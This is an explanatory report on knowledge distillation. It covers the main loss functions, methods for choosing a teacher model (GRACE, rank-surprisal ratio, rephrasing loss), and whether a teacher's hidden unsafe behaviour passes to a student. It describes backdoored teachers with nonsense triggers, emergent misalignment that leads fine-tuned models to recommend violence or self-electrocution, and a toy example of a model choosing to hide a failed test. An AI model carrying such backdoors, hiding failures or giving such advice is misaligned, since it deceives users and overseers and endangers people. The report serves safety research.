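# Choosing a teacher model for distillation, and whether its hidden unsafe behaviour passes to the student

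## What distillation is, and how a teacher's behaviour can stay hidden

Knowledge distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. The teacher is usually larger or more capable, and developers distil mainly to get most of its ability into a model that is cheaper to run. But the student may also pick up tendencies nobody meant to pass on, including unsafe ones that did not appear in the tests the developer used to choose the teacher.

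Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, wanted a practical alternative to very large networks and averages of many networks, which made the best predictions but needed too much computation to serve to large numbers of users. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, their large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one with ordinary training made 146. When they also trained the smaller network to match the large one's outputs, it made 74. They then removed every 3 from the data used for distillation. After they adjusted one parameter, the student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set, because it had learned from the small probability of "3" that the teacher assigned to images of other digits. Inspecting a student's training examples may therefore not reveal everything it learns from its teacher.

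Developers of language models distil for the same reasons. Recent examples given in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) are DeepSeek-R1, whose reasoning text was used to train smaller Qwen and Llama models, and the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families.

### Three ways to copy a teacher

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called the softmax turns those scores into probabilities. Below, $q$ is the teacher's probabilities, $p$ is the student's, $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ is the text before it. Training adjusts the student to reduce a number called the loss, and the three forms of distillation differ in what the loss measures.

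In sequence distillation the teacher writes a response and the student trains on the text. The loss is the negative log-likelihood of what the teacher wrote:

$$L_{\text{seq}} = -\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

In sequence distillation, the student trains on text the teacher wrote, and its loss falls as it gives higher probability to the tokens the teacher chose. Kim and Rush (2016) introduced this method for machine translation in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, and their student ran ten times faster than their best teacher with little drop in quality. The method needs only the teacher's text, so it works even when the developer can reach the teacher only through a paid interface.

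Logit distillation needs more access. Here the student has to match the teacher's whole distribution over next tokens at every position, and the loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another, which is zero only when they agree:

$$L_{\text{logit}} = \sum_t \sum_k q(k \mid x, y_{<t}) \log \frac{q(k \mid x, y_{<t})}{p(k \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

The inner sum runs over every token $k$ in the vocabulary. Kim and Rush write the objective as a cross-entropy, which differs from the KL divergence only by a term that doesn't depend on the student, so minimizing either one gives the same training. The simple form of the method also requires the teacher and student to share a vocabulary, so that their probabilities can be compared token by token.

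Many descriptions of logit distillation mention a temperature, written here as $\tau$. The softmax divides every logit $z_i$ by it before computing probabilities:

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/\tau)}$$

At $\tau = 1$ these are the model's ordinary probabilities, and a higher value flattens them. Hinton and colleagues used higher values because much of what a confident teacher has learned is in its very small probabilities. One handwritten 2 might get a probability of one in a million of being a 3 and one in a billion of being a 7, while for another 2 the figures are reversed. These differences carry information about the shapes of the two digits, but at $\tau = 1$ they barely affect the loss. Hinton and colleagues raised the temperature for both teacher and student during training (to 20 in the MNIST experiment) and set it back to 1 afterwards. Mansurov and colleagues instead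 distilled their language models at $\tau = 1$, using only the teacher's thousand highest-scoring tokens at each position.

On-policy distillation changes who does the writing. The student produces a complete response, or rollout, and the teacher only scores its tokens. *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) gives the default loss as the reverse KL divergence, with student and teacher swapped:

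$$L_{\text{on}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\left[\sum_t \sum_k p(k \mid x, y_{<t}) \log \frac{p(k \mid x, y_{<t})}{q(k \mid x, y_{<t})}\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}$ means an average over texts that the student writes. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) describes the same objective as a reward for each token, which is positive where the teacher gives the student's choice a higher probability than the student did and negative where the teacher gives it a lower one. This objective is useful because it gives the student feedback on its own mistakes, which it would never see in text by a better writer. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) points out that the choice of writer and the direction of the divergence are separate decisions. In practice, though, reverse KL is usually used with the student's own text.

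### What the logits reveal

A vocabulary of three tokens is enough to show why the form of distillation matters for hidden behaviour. Suppose the text so far is "The test failed, so I will", and the only possible next tokens are *fix*, *ask* and *hide*. Two teachers assign these probabilities:

| | fix | ask | hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher A | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Teacher B | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

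Teacher B is nine times as likely as Teacher A to hide the failure. Under sequence distillation, each teacher writes *fix* nine times out of ten. When that happens, a student that currently agrees with Teacher A exactly has a loss of −ln 0.90, or about 0.105. It gets the same update from either teacher, and that update slightly lowers its probability of *hide*.

Under logit distillation, the student's loss is zero against Teacher A but 0.08 × ln 9, or about 0.176, against Teacher B. The gradient for each logit is the student's probability minus the teacher's, which for Teacher B is 0 for *fix*, +0.08 for *ask* and −0.08 for *hide*. Training moves against the gradient, so a single step makes the student less likely to ask and more likely to hide, even though the word *hide* never appears in the training text. A temperature of 2 would make the signal more noticeable by raising Teacher B's probability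 of *hide* from 9% to 22%.

Sampled text also carries this information, but each sample carries only a little. In a thousand continuations of the same sentence, Teacher B would write *hide* about 90 times and Teacher A about 10, and over enough samples the two losses push the student in the same direction. But a training set seldom repeats a context exactly, so the student usually sees only one sampled token per position. If a developer always takes the teacher's most probable token, A and B produce identical data in this example.

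According to *Trust Region On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the reverse KL used in on-policy distillation strongly penalises student text that the teacher considers improbable, but puts little direct pressure on the student to adopt teacher behaviour it never produces itself. The toy example fits this pattern. If a student gives *hide* a probability of only 0.001 (and *fix* 0.989), its loss against Teacher B is about 0.32 with forward KL and 0.09 with reverse KL. On-policy distillation might therefore pass on unfamiliar bad habits less strongly, but this is an inference from the formula, and a real trait is spread over far more than one token.

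### Three kinds of hidden behaviour

In this report, a teacher's behaviour is hidden when the tests used to choose the teacher do not reveal it. Those tests are most often accuracy benchmarks, which are lists of questions with known answers, scored by the share the model gets right.

A broad trait is a tendency that shows across many prompts, such as deceiving users or accepting harm to reach a goal. Accuracy benchmarks miss it because a model can solve an arithmetic problem correctly and still give vicious advice to someone short of money. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, measured both misbehaviour and accuracy. They fine-tuned (further trained) eight open models on thirteen datasets known to cause bad behaviour, then scored eight kinds of misbehaviour on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible rate. Llama-3.3-70B's misbehaviour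 score averaged 0.306, while its accuracy on three capability tests fell by 1.7 percentage points. Qwen3-8B averaged 0.236, and its accuracy rose by a point. Accuracy alone would not have revealed the change in either model. However, Ministral-3-14B, which had the highest misbehaviour score, also lost 6.7 points of accuracy, so some of its apparent misbehaviour may be incompetence, and most of the models became less coherent.

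A backdoor is narrower than a broad trait because the behaviour appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, and benchmark questions do not contain it. Mansurov and colleagues built teachers that refused 98.5% to 100% of requests containing a trigger such as the nonsense word "BadMagic", but only 2% to 5.5% of the same requests without it. In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) likewise found that a teacher with a backdoor for harmful answers still performed very well on standard benchmarks. More varied questions might well reveal a broad trait, but they will not reveal a backdoor unless one of them happens to contain the trigger.

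Benchmark knowledge is what a teacher gains by training on the test. It is not dangerous in itself, but it distorts the scores developers use to choose teachers. When Mansurov and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B on questions from GPQA, a graduate-level science test with four options per question, its score rose from 24.20%, about chance level, to 56.57%. Developers cannot detect this problem from the benchmark score alone, because its only effect on the score is to raise it.

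### How researchers make a misaligned teacher

To study what passes to a student, an experimenter needs a teacher with a known fault. An easy way to make one is with a system prompt, a standing instruction at the start of the conversation for the model to have some preference or character. The student later trains on the teacher's responses but not the instruction. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025), a study of traits that pass through unrelated data such as lists of numbers, used some teachers made this way and others made by fine-tuning.

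Fine-tuning can produce a much broader fault than the training data would suggest. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on programming answers with security holes that the user had not asked for, and the model then misbehaved on questions unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. Domingues and colleagues recount that it told users to electrocute themselves and suggested violence as a way to make quick cash. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) reports that, in the original experiment, models trained on secure code did not show the effect, and neither did models trained on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching purposes. The apparent intent behind the insecure code therefore seems to matter.

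*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reproduced the result and extended it to bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. For each field, Wang and colleagues generated 6,000 user questions and paired them with correct, subtly wrong or obviously wrong answers. Training on wrong answers in any field made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, which they defined as showing malicious intent or promoting illegal or unethical acts, while training on correct answers did not. Asked for ten quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Wang and colleagues note that this could itself be a kind of distillation, since the wrong answers came from a model instructed to be wrong. But they also got the effect from reinforcement learning, where the model receives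 only a numerical reward for each answer, and took this as a hint that a general "bad character" is already present in the model and easy to bring out.

The recipe does not always produce a misaligned model. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports six attempts in which ordinary chat made up half the training data, and only one model became significantly misaligned, at a rate of 18%. In the tests by Domingues and colleagues, Qwen3.8-27B hardly changed (0.001 on their scale), possibly because their fine-tuning method left much of its unusual architecture untouched. The effect is also easy to undo. Wang and colleagues suppressed the misalignment from insecure code with 200 benign examples. An experimenter therefore has to check that the teacher is misaligned before drawing conclusions from a well-behaved student.

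### Inheritance and erosion

If a student becomes less safe after distillation, it may have picked up unsafe behaviour from its teacher. Alternatively, the extra training may have weakened safeguards the student already had, in which case almost any teacher would have had the same effect.

Erosion is a substantial effect. As a baseline for their backdoor experiments, De Muri and colleagues distilled small Llama students from a clean teacher, meaning one with no backdoor. Those students still gave harmful answers to about 10% of harmful requests, and to about 20% when the distillation data consisted of mathematics problems. The teacher was clean in both cases, so the extra ten points came with the choice of data. Anyone who had used a suspect teacher on that mathematics data without a baseline would probably have blamed the teacher for all the harmful answers.

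Researchers disagree along similar lines about emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) hypothesises that training on insecure code causes broad misbehaviour by eroding earlier alignment. But Wang and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, and so had few safeguards to lose. Fine-tuning on wrong answers made it about as misaligned as it made the ordinary version, so erosion is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Safeguards still matter, because in the same group's reinforcement-learning runs, models without safety training ended up considerably worse than models with it.

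To separate the two in a student, an experimenter trains two copies of it on the same prompts with the same settings, one from the suspect teacher and one from a clean teacher. If $h$ is the rate of harmful behaviour, the total change splits in two:

$$h_{\text{suspect}} - h_{\text{before}} = (h_{\text{suspect}} - h_{\text{clean}}) + (h_{\text{clean}} - h_{\text{before}})$$

The first bracket estimates inheritance, and the second estimates the effect of further training regardless of the teacher's fault. The same subtraction works for any property. When Mansurov and colleagues trained a small Qwen student on number sequences from the teacher that had been trained on GPQA, its score on that test rose by 3.54 points. Number sequences from a clean teacher raised it by 2.02 points, leaving a difference of 1.52 points, or three questions on a test of 198. With ordinary written answers instead,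 the clean teacher added nothing and the test-trained teacher added 5.05 points. This is much stronger evidence of inheritance, though it still comes from a single training run.

The subtraction is most reliable when the two teachers differ only in the fault, as they do when an experimenter has added it to one of them. Commercial models don't come with an otherwise identical version that lacks the fault. The nearest substitute is to give several teachers the same prompts, train identical students on the responses, and check whether worse-behaved teachers produce worse-behaved students. Erosion alone would not produce that pattern, but some other difference between the teachers might.

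## Choosing a teacher by the student's expected performance

The teacher with the best benchmark scores often doesn't produce the best student, as researchers have found in both image classifiers and language models. Developers who can choose between several teachers still usually take the most capable one, which *When the Strongest Teacher Is Not the Best Teacher* (Hu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes as common practice for language models. They reason that a model that solves more problems should have more to pass on. This method also takes the least work, because benchmark scores are easy to look up (though training on the test can inflate them), whereas comparing teachers directly means generating a full set of responses from each one and training a student on every set. Several groups now score teachers by how well their responses suit a particular student.

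### The capacity gap in image classifiers

Cho and Hariharan (2019), in *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation*, trained small image classifiers with a series of larger and larger teachers. One experiment used ImageNet, a big collection of labelled photographs, and a student called ResNet18, from a family of networks in which a higher number means more layers. Without any teacher, ResNet18 got 30.24% of the test images wrong. With a teacher, it did slightly worse:

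| Teacher | Teacher's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 30.24% | 30.57% |
| ResNet34 | 26.70% | 30.79% |
| ResNet50 | 23.85% | 30.95% |

The most accurate teacher produced the least accurate student. The students' accuracies differ by less than 0.4 points, which would be weak evidence by itself, but Cho and Hariharan saw a similar pattern on CIFAR-10, a smaller image dataset, where they repeated each experiment five times. There, student accuracy rose with teacher size at first and then fell.

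Cho and Hariharan concluded that the student could not imitate the largest teachers because it had too little capacity to represent what they had learned, a mismatch called the capacity gap. On CIFAR-10, one small student disagreed with its teacher on 6.32% of test images when the teacher was three times as wide as the student, and on 7.01% when it was eight times as wide. They also found that raising the temperature made no difference, which is evidence against another possible explanation, that the teacher is overconfident. A very accurate teacher may put almost all its probability on the right label, which leaves the student little to learn beyond the label itself. A higher temperature should then help, because it flattens the teacher's probabilities.

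Cho and Hariharan's ImageNet figures fit the explanation less well. In the ordinary runs, the student's distillation loss on test images was highest with the smallest teacher (3.358) and much lower with the largest (1.721). The loss rose steadily with teacher size only when they stopped distillation partway and finished training the student on the true labels. This also made distillation worthwhile, with student errors between 29.01% and 29.35%, although the smallest teacher was still the best. Distilling in stages through a medium-sized model did not help. Their remedy was to stop the teacher's own training early, so that it settled on a solution a small student could reach.

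*How to Choose Your Teacher for Fine Grained Image Recognition* (Gosal, Rios and colleagues, 2026) revives overconfidence as an explanation. The researchers ran 1,216 experiments on telling apart similar things, such as species of bird. They scored each of eight teachers by dividing its highest logit by its second-highest and averaging over the training images, so a confident teacher gets a high ratio. The strength of the correlation between this ratio and the student's accuracy averaged 0.629, against 0.524 for the teacher's own accuracy, and the largest teacher consistently had the highest ratio. The ratio is a rough measure of confidence, though, because adding the same number to every logit changes it without changing the teacher's probabilities.

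The amount of data also matters. *Small for Small* reports that when little distillation data is available, smaller, less confident or partly trained teachers do better than larger or fully trained ones on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. A developer may therefore need a different teacher for a small dataset than for a large one, even with the same student.

### Stronger language models as teachers

Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning*, looked for the same effect in instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on requests paired with good responses. They trained five base models on responses written by twenty teacher models. Larger and stronger teachers were not necessarily better for smaller models, a result they call the Larger Models' Paradox. They argue that existing measures of teacher quality are poor predictors of a teacher's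 effect on a student because they ignore the compatibility between the two. Their own measure, the Compatibility-Adjusted Reward, predicted this effect better than almost all the alternatives they tried.

In *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison. They had eleven reasoning models, with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters, each write long worked solutions to 5,000 maths problems. They trained five students on each teacher's solutions, giving 55 teacher-student pairs, and tested the students on four maths benchmarks. They repeated the process three times with fresh solutions and averaged the results.

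The largest teacher, DeepSeek-R1, averaged 91.1% on those benchmarks and brought the student Qwen-2.5-3B to 29.6%. Qwen-3-8B averaged only 82.5% but brought the same student to 34.2%. Magistral-Small scored lowest of the eleven teachers, at 71.0%, but all five students did better with it than with GPT-OSS-120B, which scored 88.3%. Yang and colleagues suggest that the reasoning style of a distant model family is harder for students to learn. They found an average Spearman correlation of 0.23 between the teacher's accuracy and the student's, where 1 means the two rankings match exactly and 0 means they are unrelated.

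Strong and weak teachers might also differ in which problems they get right. To control for this, Hu and colleagues kept only the questions that all nine of their teachers had answered correctly. They trained Qwen2.5 students of three sizes on the answers, and the more accurate teachers still didn't consistently produce more accurate students. Since every answer was correct, the differences in student accuracy must have come from how the teachers wrote the answers.

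Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, tested logit distillation during pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict large amounts of general text. They built 24 teachers with the same basic design, in four sizes and with six amounts of training. The student had 1.7 billion parameters and always trained on 50 billion tokens. Its loss mixed ordinary next-token prediction with imitation of the teacher:

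$$L = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{text}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{logit}}$$

Lu and Liu tried six values of $\alpha$ for each teacher and reported the best. Among teachers trained on 300 billion tokens, the one the same size as the student raised the student's average accuracy on 15 benchmarks by 4.3%. A teacher with 3.8 billion parameters raised it by 3.5%, and one with 8 billion by 2.8%. More training could also make a large teacher less useful. The 8-billion-parameter teacher helped the student most (4.3%) when it had trained on 30 billion tokens, though its own accuracy kept rising long after that.

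These are relative gains on a baseline of about 40%, so the best and worst of the three teachers differ by only about 0.6 percentage points, and Lu and Liu note that benchmark accuracy was their noisiest measure. A stronger teacher still seems to help, but only up to a point. A teacher weaker than the student could help, with a gain of 1.3% in one case, but most teachers trained on only 10 billion tokens lowered the student's accuracy.

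### How much the gap matters in practice

Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026), in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, accept that the capacity gap exists but doubt that it should decide which teacher a developer uses. Chain-of-thought distillation trains the student on a teacher's step-by-step reasoning. Kajitsuka and colleagues first repeated maths experiments that Li and colleagues published in 2025 as evidence for the gap, and added the student's score before distillation, which the original comparison lacked.

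Distillation made the student worse in most cases. The students were Qwen2.5 models that were already instruction-tuned and could solve many of the problems without help, and Kajitsuka and colleagues suspect that the new training overwrote some of this ability. If both teachers make the student worse, the "better" teacher is only the less harmful one. A method that had appeared to reduce the capacity gap worked largely because its settings gave the student fewer updates, and so less chance to get worse.

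They also object to keeping only the problems that both teachers solve. Hu and colleagues had good reason to use a filter of this kind, since it isolates the effect of how an answer is written. But a developer would use every problem the teacher solves, and the filter removes the advantage a stronger teacher has from solving more problems, including harder ones.

For their own test, Kajitsuka and colleagues used BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 varied reasoning tasks, and kept the 15 on which the teachers' average score was more than 30 points above the students'. Every student was smaller than its teacher, and each teacher contributed all the examples it had solved. They compared a teacher with 14 billion parameters to one with 72 billion, and Qwen2.5-32B, which reasons briefly, to QwQ-32B-Preview, which reasons at length. They counted a result as a capacity-gap effect when the smallest students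 did better with the weaker teacher and that advantage shrank or reversed with larger students.

Distillation reliably helped on 11 tasks in the comparison of sizes, and the capacity gap appeared in eight of them. In the comparison of short and long reasoning, the gap appeared in only two of ten. On tasks where one teacher was far better than the other, such as sorting words or closing brackets in the right order, the better teacher's students did as well as the other's or better. Kajitsuka and colleagues therefore advise developers to check first that distillation improves on the original student. If it does, and the candidate teachers differ greatly in performance, they recommend choosing the stronger teacher.

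The effect appeared in eight of eleven tasks, which is a lot if it is supposed to matter little, so the experiment is better evidence against a rule of avoiding strong teachers than against the gap itself. The advice is also unreliable across model families. Kajitsuka and colleagues repeated their experiment with Gemma-2 teachers and Qwen2.5 students and report that the findings held. But in experiments by Yang and colleagues, GPT-OSS-120B was 17 points more accurate than Magistral-Small and was the worse teacher for all five students. A developer choosing between teachers from different companies needs to know something about how each one's text affects the student.

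### GRACE: scoring a teacher from the student's gradients

Panigrahi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *In Good GRACEs*, compared 15 teachers at eight sampling temperatures each. Finding the best of these 120 combinations by trial would take 120 training runs for each student. Their score, GRACE, needs only the undistilled student and a small sample of each teacher's outputs.

The calculation starts with 512 prompts and four responses to each, about a sixtieth of the full training set. For every response $y$ to a prompt $x$, Panigrahi and colleagues compute the gradient of the student's loss, $g(x,y)$. This is a list of numbers, one per parameter, that describes how training on the response would change the student. They don't apply the change. Because a gradient for a model of this size has a billion or more entries, they compress it to 512 with a random projection $\Pi$. They also multiply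 by the logarithm of the response's length $|y|$, since averaging over a long response tends to produce a smaller gradient:

$$h(x,y) = \log|y| \cdot \Pi\, g(x,y)$$

The simplest measure is the average squared size of these gradients. A small value suggests that the teacher's responses are close to what the student can already do. Another measure is how widely the gradients spread across different directions, which reflects the variety of the data. Neither measure works by itself. For example, the spread was greatest when the student acted as its own teacher, because near-random responses produce gradients in all directions, but a student trained that way reached only 4% accuracy.

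GRACE combines the two measures. It divides the prompts into $C = 10$ groups and compares the gradients in each group, $D_i$, with those in the other nine, $D_{-i}$:

$$\text{GRACE} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C} \text{Tr}\left(\hat\Sigma(D_{-i})^{-1}\,\Sigma(D_i)\right)$$

Here $\Sigma(D_i)$ is the average of $h h^\top$ over the group, a matrix that measures how large the gradients are in each direction. The matrix $\hat\Sigma(D_{-i})$ is the same average over the other nine groups, but with every gradient first scaled to length 1 and a small constant added for stability. Tr is the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries. In effect, the formula divides the squared size of a gradient in each direction by how common that direction is among the other responses.

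Suppose 90% of the spread in the other nine groups lies along one direction and 10% along another. If we ignore the stabilising constant, a gradient of length 1 adds 1/0.9, or about 1.1, to the score when it points in the common direction, and 1/0.1, or 10, when it points in the rare one. A low score is better because it means the teacher's responses would change the student modestly and in similar ways, so what the student learns shouldn't depend heavily on a few examples. Panigrahi and colleagues also prove that, for a single training update, the score limits how much the result can depend on any one prompt.

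They then trained students on all the teachers to test the predictions. For a Llama student with one billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems, GRACE had a correlation of 0.86 with the student's final accuracy. The correlation was 0.11 for the teacher's own accuracy and 0.44 for the student's initial loss on the teacher's responses. With OLMo-1B as the student, GRACE's correlation was 0.74.

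The practical benefit of GRACE can be measured by regret, the number of points a student loses compared with a student of the best available teacher. On GSM8K, choosing the best-performing teacher, Llama-70B, gave a regret of 7.7 points, while choosing the teacher with the lowest GRACE score gave 0.3. On MATH, a harder set of competition problems, the corresponding regrets for a larger Llama student were 5.9 and 3.9. GRACE also came close to the best sampling temperature for one teacher, selecting 0.9 when the best was 0.8. It doesn't simply give the best scores to teachers from the student's own model family, and the small Llama model did learn more from a Qwen teacher than from any Llama teacher.

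GRACE does not measure whether an answer is correct, and Panigrahi and colleagues describe how a teacher could score well even if the student learns nothing useful. If the teacher repeats itself before answering, the repeated text becomes easy to predict, so the gradients shrink and the score improves. They say that capable teachers rarely do this. But *Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (2026) reports that a different method, which selects responses by their likelihood, did favour repetitive text in some cases.

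### The rank-surprisal ratio

Yang and colleagues wanted a score that could be computed without gradients. They build it from two numbers for each token $t_k$ in a teacher's response. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability the student gives the token, so an unlikely token has high surprisal. Rank is the token's position in the student's list of candidates, with 1 for the most probable.

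Surprisal alone is a poor guide. For the student Qwen-2.5-7B, the text of Magistral-Small had an average surprisal of 0.55 and produced an accuracy of 47.6%. Qwen-3-8B's text was somewhat less predictable, at 0.65, and produced 52.0%. But GPT-OSS-20B's text, at 1.36, produced only 42.7%. Text that is too familiar teaches the student little, and text that is too strange is hard to learn from. Yang and colleagues look for responses whose tokens have low probability but still rank near the top, which suggests that the student had considered them without preferring them. Their rank-surprisal ratio (RSR) divides one total by the other:

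$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\sum_k \min(\text{Rank}(t_k),\, 100)}{\sum_k \text{Surprisal}(t_k)}$$

A low ratio is better. The cap of 100 prevents a few very strange tokens from dominating the sum.

As a toy example, suppose the prompt is "What is 5 × 14?" and the teacher answers "Half of 140 is 70". If each word or number is one token, the student might give them these values:

| Token | Student's probability | Rank | Surprisal |
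|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.05 | 4 | 3.00 |
| of | 0.90 | 1 | 0.11 |
| 140 | 0.20 | 2 | 1.61 |
| is | 0.80 | 1 | 0.22 |
| 70 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.05 |
| **Total** | | **9** | **4.98** |

The ratio is 9 / 4.98, or about 1.8. If a second teacher writes "5 × 14 = 70", and the student gives each of the five tokens a probability of 0.9 and a rank of 1, the ranks add up to 5 and the surprisals to 0.53, for a ratio of 9.5. This answer scores badly because the student would have written it anyway. A third teacher uses odd notation, so three tokens again have probability 0.9 but the other two have probability 0.0005 and rank 150. The cap reduces those two ranks to 100, so the totals are 203 and 15.5 and the ratio is 13.1. The first answer scores best because it uses a method that the student can use but seldom does.

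Differences between real teachers are much smaller. In one comparison of six teachers for Qwen-2.5-7B, the ratio was 2.89 for the best teacher and 3.83 for the worst. Across all eleven teachers, the correlation between RSR and the student's final accuracy averaged 0.86 over the five students, compared with 0.59 for GRACE in the same experiments. Some of RSR's advantage may come from tuning, since its correlation fell to 0.70 with a cap of 50 and 0.82 with a cap of 500.

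To simulate a developer on a small budget, Yang and colleagues then calculated RSR for six of the teachers from just 200 responses each. Students of the two teachers that RSR ranked highest averaged 48.3%. A perfect choice of teachers would have given 48.7%, and choosing by GRACE gave 45.6%.

Adapting the score to each student did not improve the first choice of teacher. RSR ranked Qwen-3-30B-Thinking first for all five students, and a developer choosing by benchmark score would have picked the same model, because it was the most accurate of the six candidates. RSR was better only for the second choice, where its students averaged 47.9%, against 43.7% for students of the second most accurate teacher.

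The evidence for RSR is stronger when it is used to choose individual responses. For each of the 5,000 problems, Yang and colleagues had 33 solutions, three from each teacher, and kept the one with the lowest ratio. The student Qwen-3-14B scored 78.6% after training on this mixture, compared with 70.2% after training on randomly chosen solutions and 77.4% with its best single teacher. For four of the five students, the mixture beat any one teacher's solutions.

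### Rephrasing loss

GRACE and RSR both need complete responses, which are expensive when a model reasons for thousands of tokens. Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Weeks to Hours*, use only the beginning. They observe that a reasoning model usually starts by summarising the problem in its own words, and they choose the teacher whose opening tokens have the lowest average loss under the student before any fine-tuning. In effect this is a rephrasing loss, the sequence-distillation loss averaged over the first $K$ tokens of the responses to $n$ problems:

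$$L_{\text{rephrase}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=1}^{K} -\log p(y_{i,t} \mid x_i, y_{i,<t})$$

In a related step, Jin and colleagues use the first 100 tokens to estimate each problem's difficulty, so generating enough text to compare teachers takes very little compute.

They report that 5,000 examples prepared with their full method taught maths as well as 89,000 carefully filtered examples from an existing dataset, and that 7,500 examples did 2.5% better. But the full method also selects difficult and varied problems, so these results don't show how much the choice of teacher contributed. Another reason for doubt is that Panigrahi and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both found the student's loss on whole responses to be a weak guide to choosing a teacher. Loss on the opening may work better because it reflects whether the student and teacher interpret a problem in the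 same way, but it doesn't measure anything the teacher does later in the response.

### Choosing among correct answers

Hu and colleagues let the choice of teacher vary from question to question. They collect correct answers from up to 30 teachers and give each one a score for how much effort it would cost the student to learn:

$$S = (1-\lambda)\, d_A^2\, \lVert\mu_A\rVert^2 + \lambda\, d_A\, d_Q\, (\mu_A^\top \mu_Q)$$

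Here $d_A$ and $d_Q$ are the student's average surprisal on the answer and on the question. The vectors $\mu_A$ and $\mu_Q$ are the averages of the student's internal activations over the answer and the question, with each activation vector scaled to length 1 before averaging, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. The formula approximates the size of the gradient without computing the gradient itself. Hu and colleagues sort the answers to each question by this score and draw one at random from the lowest fifth. They recalculate the scores after a round of training because the student has changed.

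The method was tested on six students. For the three Qwen2.5 students, the average score over six tests was 3.2 to 3.5 points higher than with GRACE, the next best method.

This score and RSR favour opposite kinds of answer. In the toy example, average surprisal is about 0.1 for "5 × 14 = 70" and 1.0 for "Half of 140 is 70". If the activations are similar, the plain answer does better on Hu and colleagues' score but worse on RSR, which penalises it as too familiar. With Qwen2.5-7B as the student, GRACE averaged 56.8 and RSR 46.9 in Hu and colleagues' tests, the reverse of the order that Yang and colleagues found.

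The difference may come from the students. Yang and colleagues took models straight from pretraining and trained them on long reasoning, while Hu and colleagues used models that had already been instruction-tuned. For an instruction-tuned student, a safe choice of data might be whatever changes it least. Kajitsuka and colleagues found that this kind of student lost accuracy in distillation, and Hu and colleagues' main results don't include the students' scores before training, so their method might be finding the most helpful data or only the least harmful. Each of the three scores did best in the experiments of the people who proposed it, so developers have no neutral comparison.

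Work on on-policy distillation tends to favour unfamiliar teachers. *Every Token Needs Its Own Teacher* (2026) selects a teacher for each token the student writes, and reports that the most useful one always had probabilities far from the student's. *Overtaught, Underlearned* (2026) partly avoids the question of familiarity by looking for representative solutions. It takes the correct answers from a recorded discussion between models and compares the student's internal representations of them.

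A response can pass a correctness check and still contain unrelated text. In an example from *Don't Discard Your Rollouts*, a model had to write a short program that removes duplicates from a list. One response contained a correct program followed by code about Android permissions, and was 6,945 tokens long in total. It passed because the checker extracted and ran only the program, but a student would have trained on the whole response. Another correct response from the same model was 114 tokens long.

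### Inputs, validation and safety

| Score | What it takes as input | What its designers validated it against |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of top two logits | Teacher's logits on training images | Student accuracy on eight image datasets |
| GRACE | Student's gradients on 2,048 responses per teacher | Student accuracy on GSM8K and MATH, with a preliminary test on science questions |
| Rank-surprisal ratio | Student's token probabilities on as few as 200 responses per teacher | Student accuracy on four maths benchmarks, with an extra test on GPQA |
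| Rephrasing loss | Student's token probabilities on the openings of responses | Student accuracy in maths, medicine and physics, for the full data-selection method |
| Hu and colleagues' learning cost | Student's token probabilities and activations on answers, after a correctness check for maths | Student accuracy on four maths datasets, and scores on two general benchmarks (IFEval and LiveBench) |

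None of these validations measures safety. In the main texts of their papers, Panigrahi and colleagues, Yang and colleagues, Hu and colleagues, and Gosal and colleagues report no test of whether a student deceives users, accepts harm to reach a goal or complies with dangerous requests. Lu and Liu come closest by including TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common human falsehoods, but they average its score with those of 14 other benchmarks, most of which test knowledge, reasoning or reading comprehension.

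These scores are unlikely to detect an unsafe teacher by accident, because all but the logit ratio use nothing from the teacher except text it has written, usually solutions to maths problems. Two teachers that write the same solutions get the same score, even if they behave differently elsewhere. *Imprinting* (2026) used a similar pair of teachers. One was inclined to accept harm and the other to avoid it, but both supplied correct answers to the same science and maths questions. Selecting for compatibility could even increase the risk, if text that is easy for a student to learn from also passes on the teacher's traits more easily. Researchers would have to measure the students' behaviour as well as their accuracy to find out.

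## DeepSeek-R1 and its distilled students

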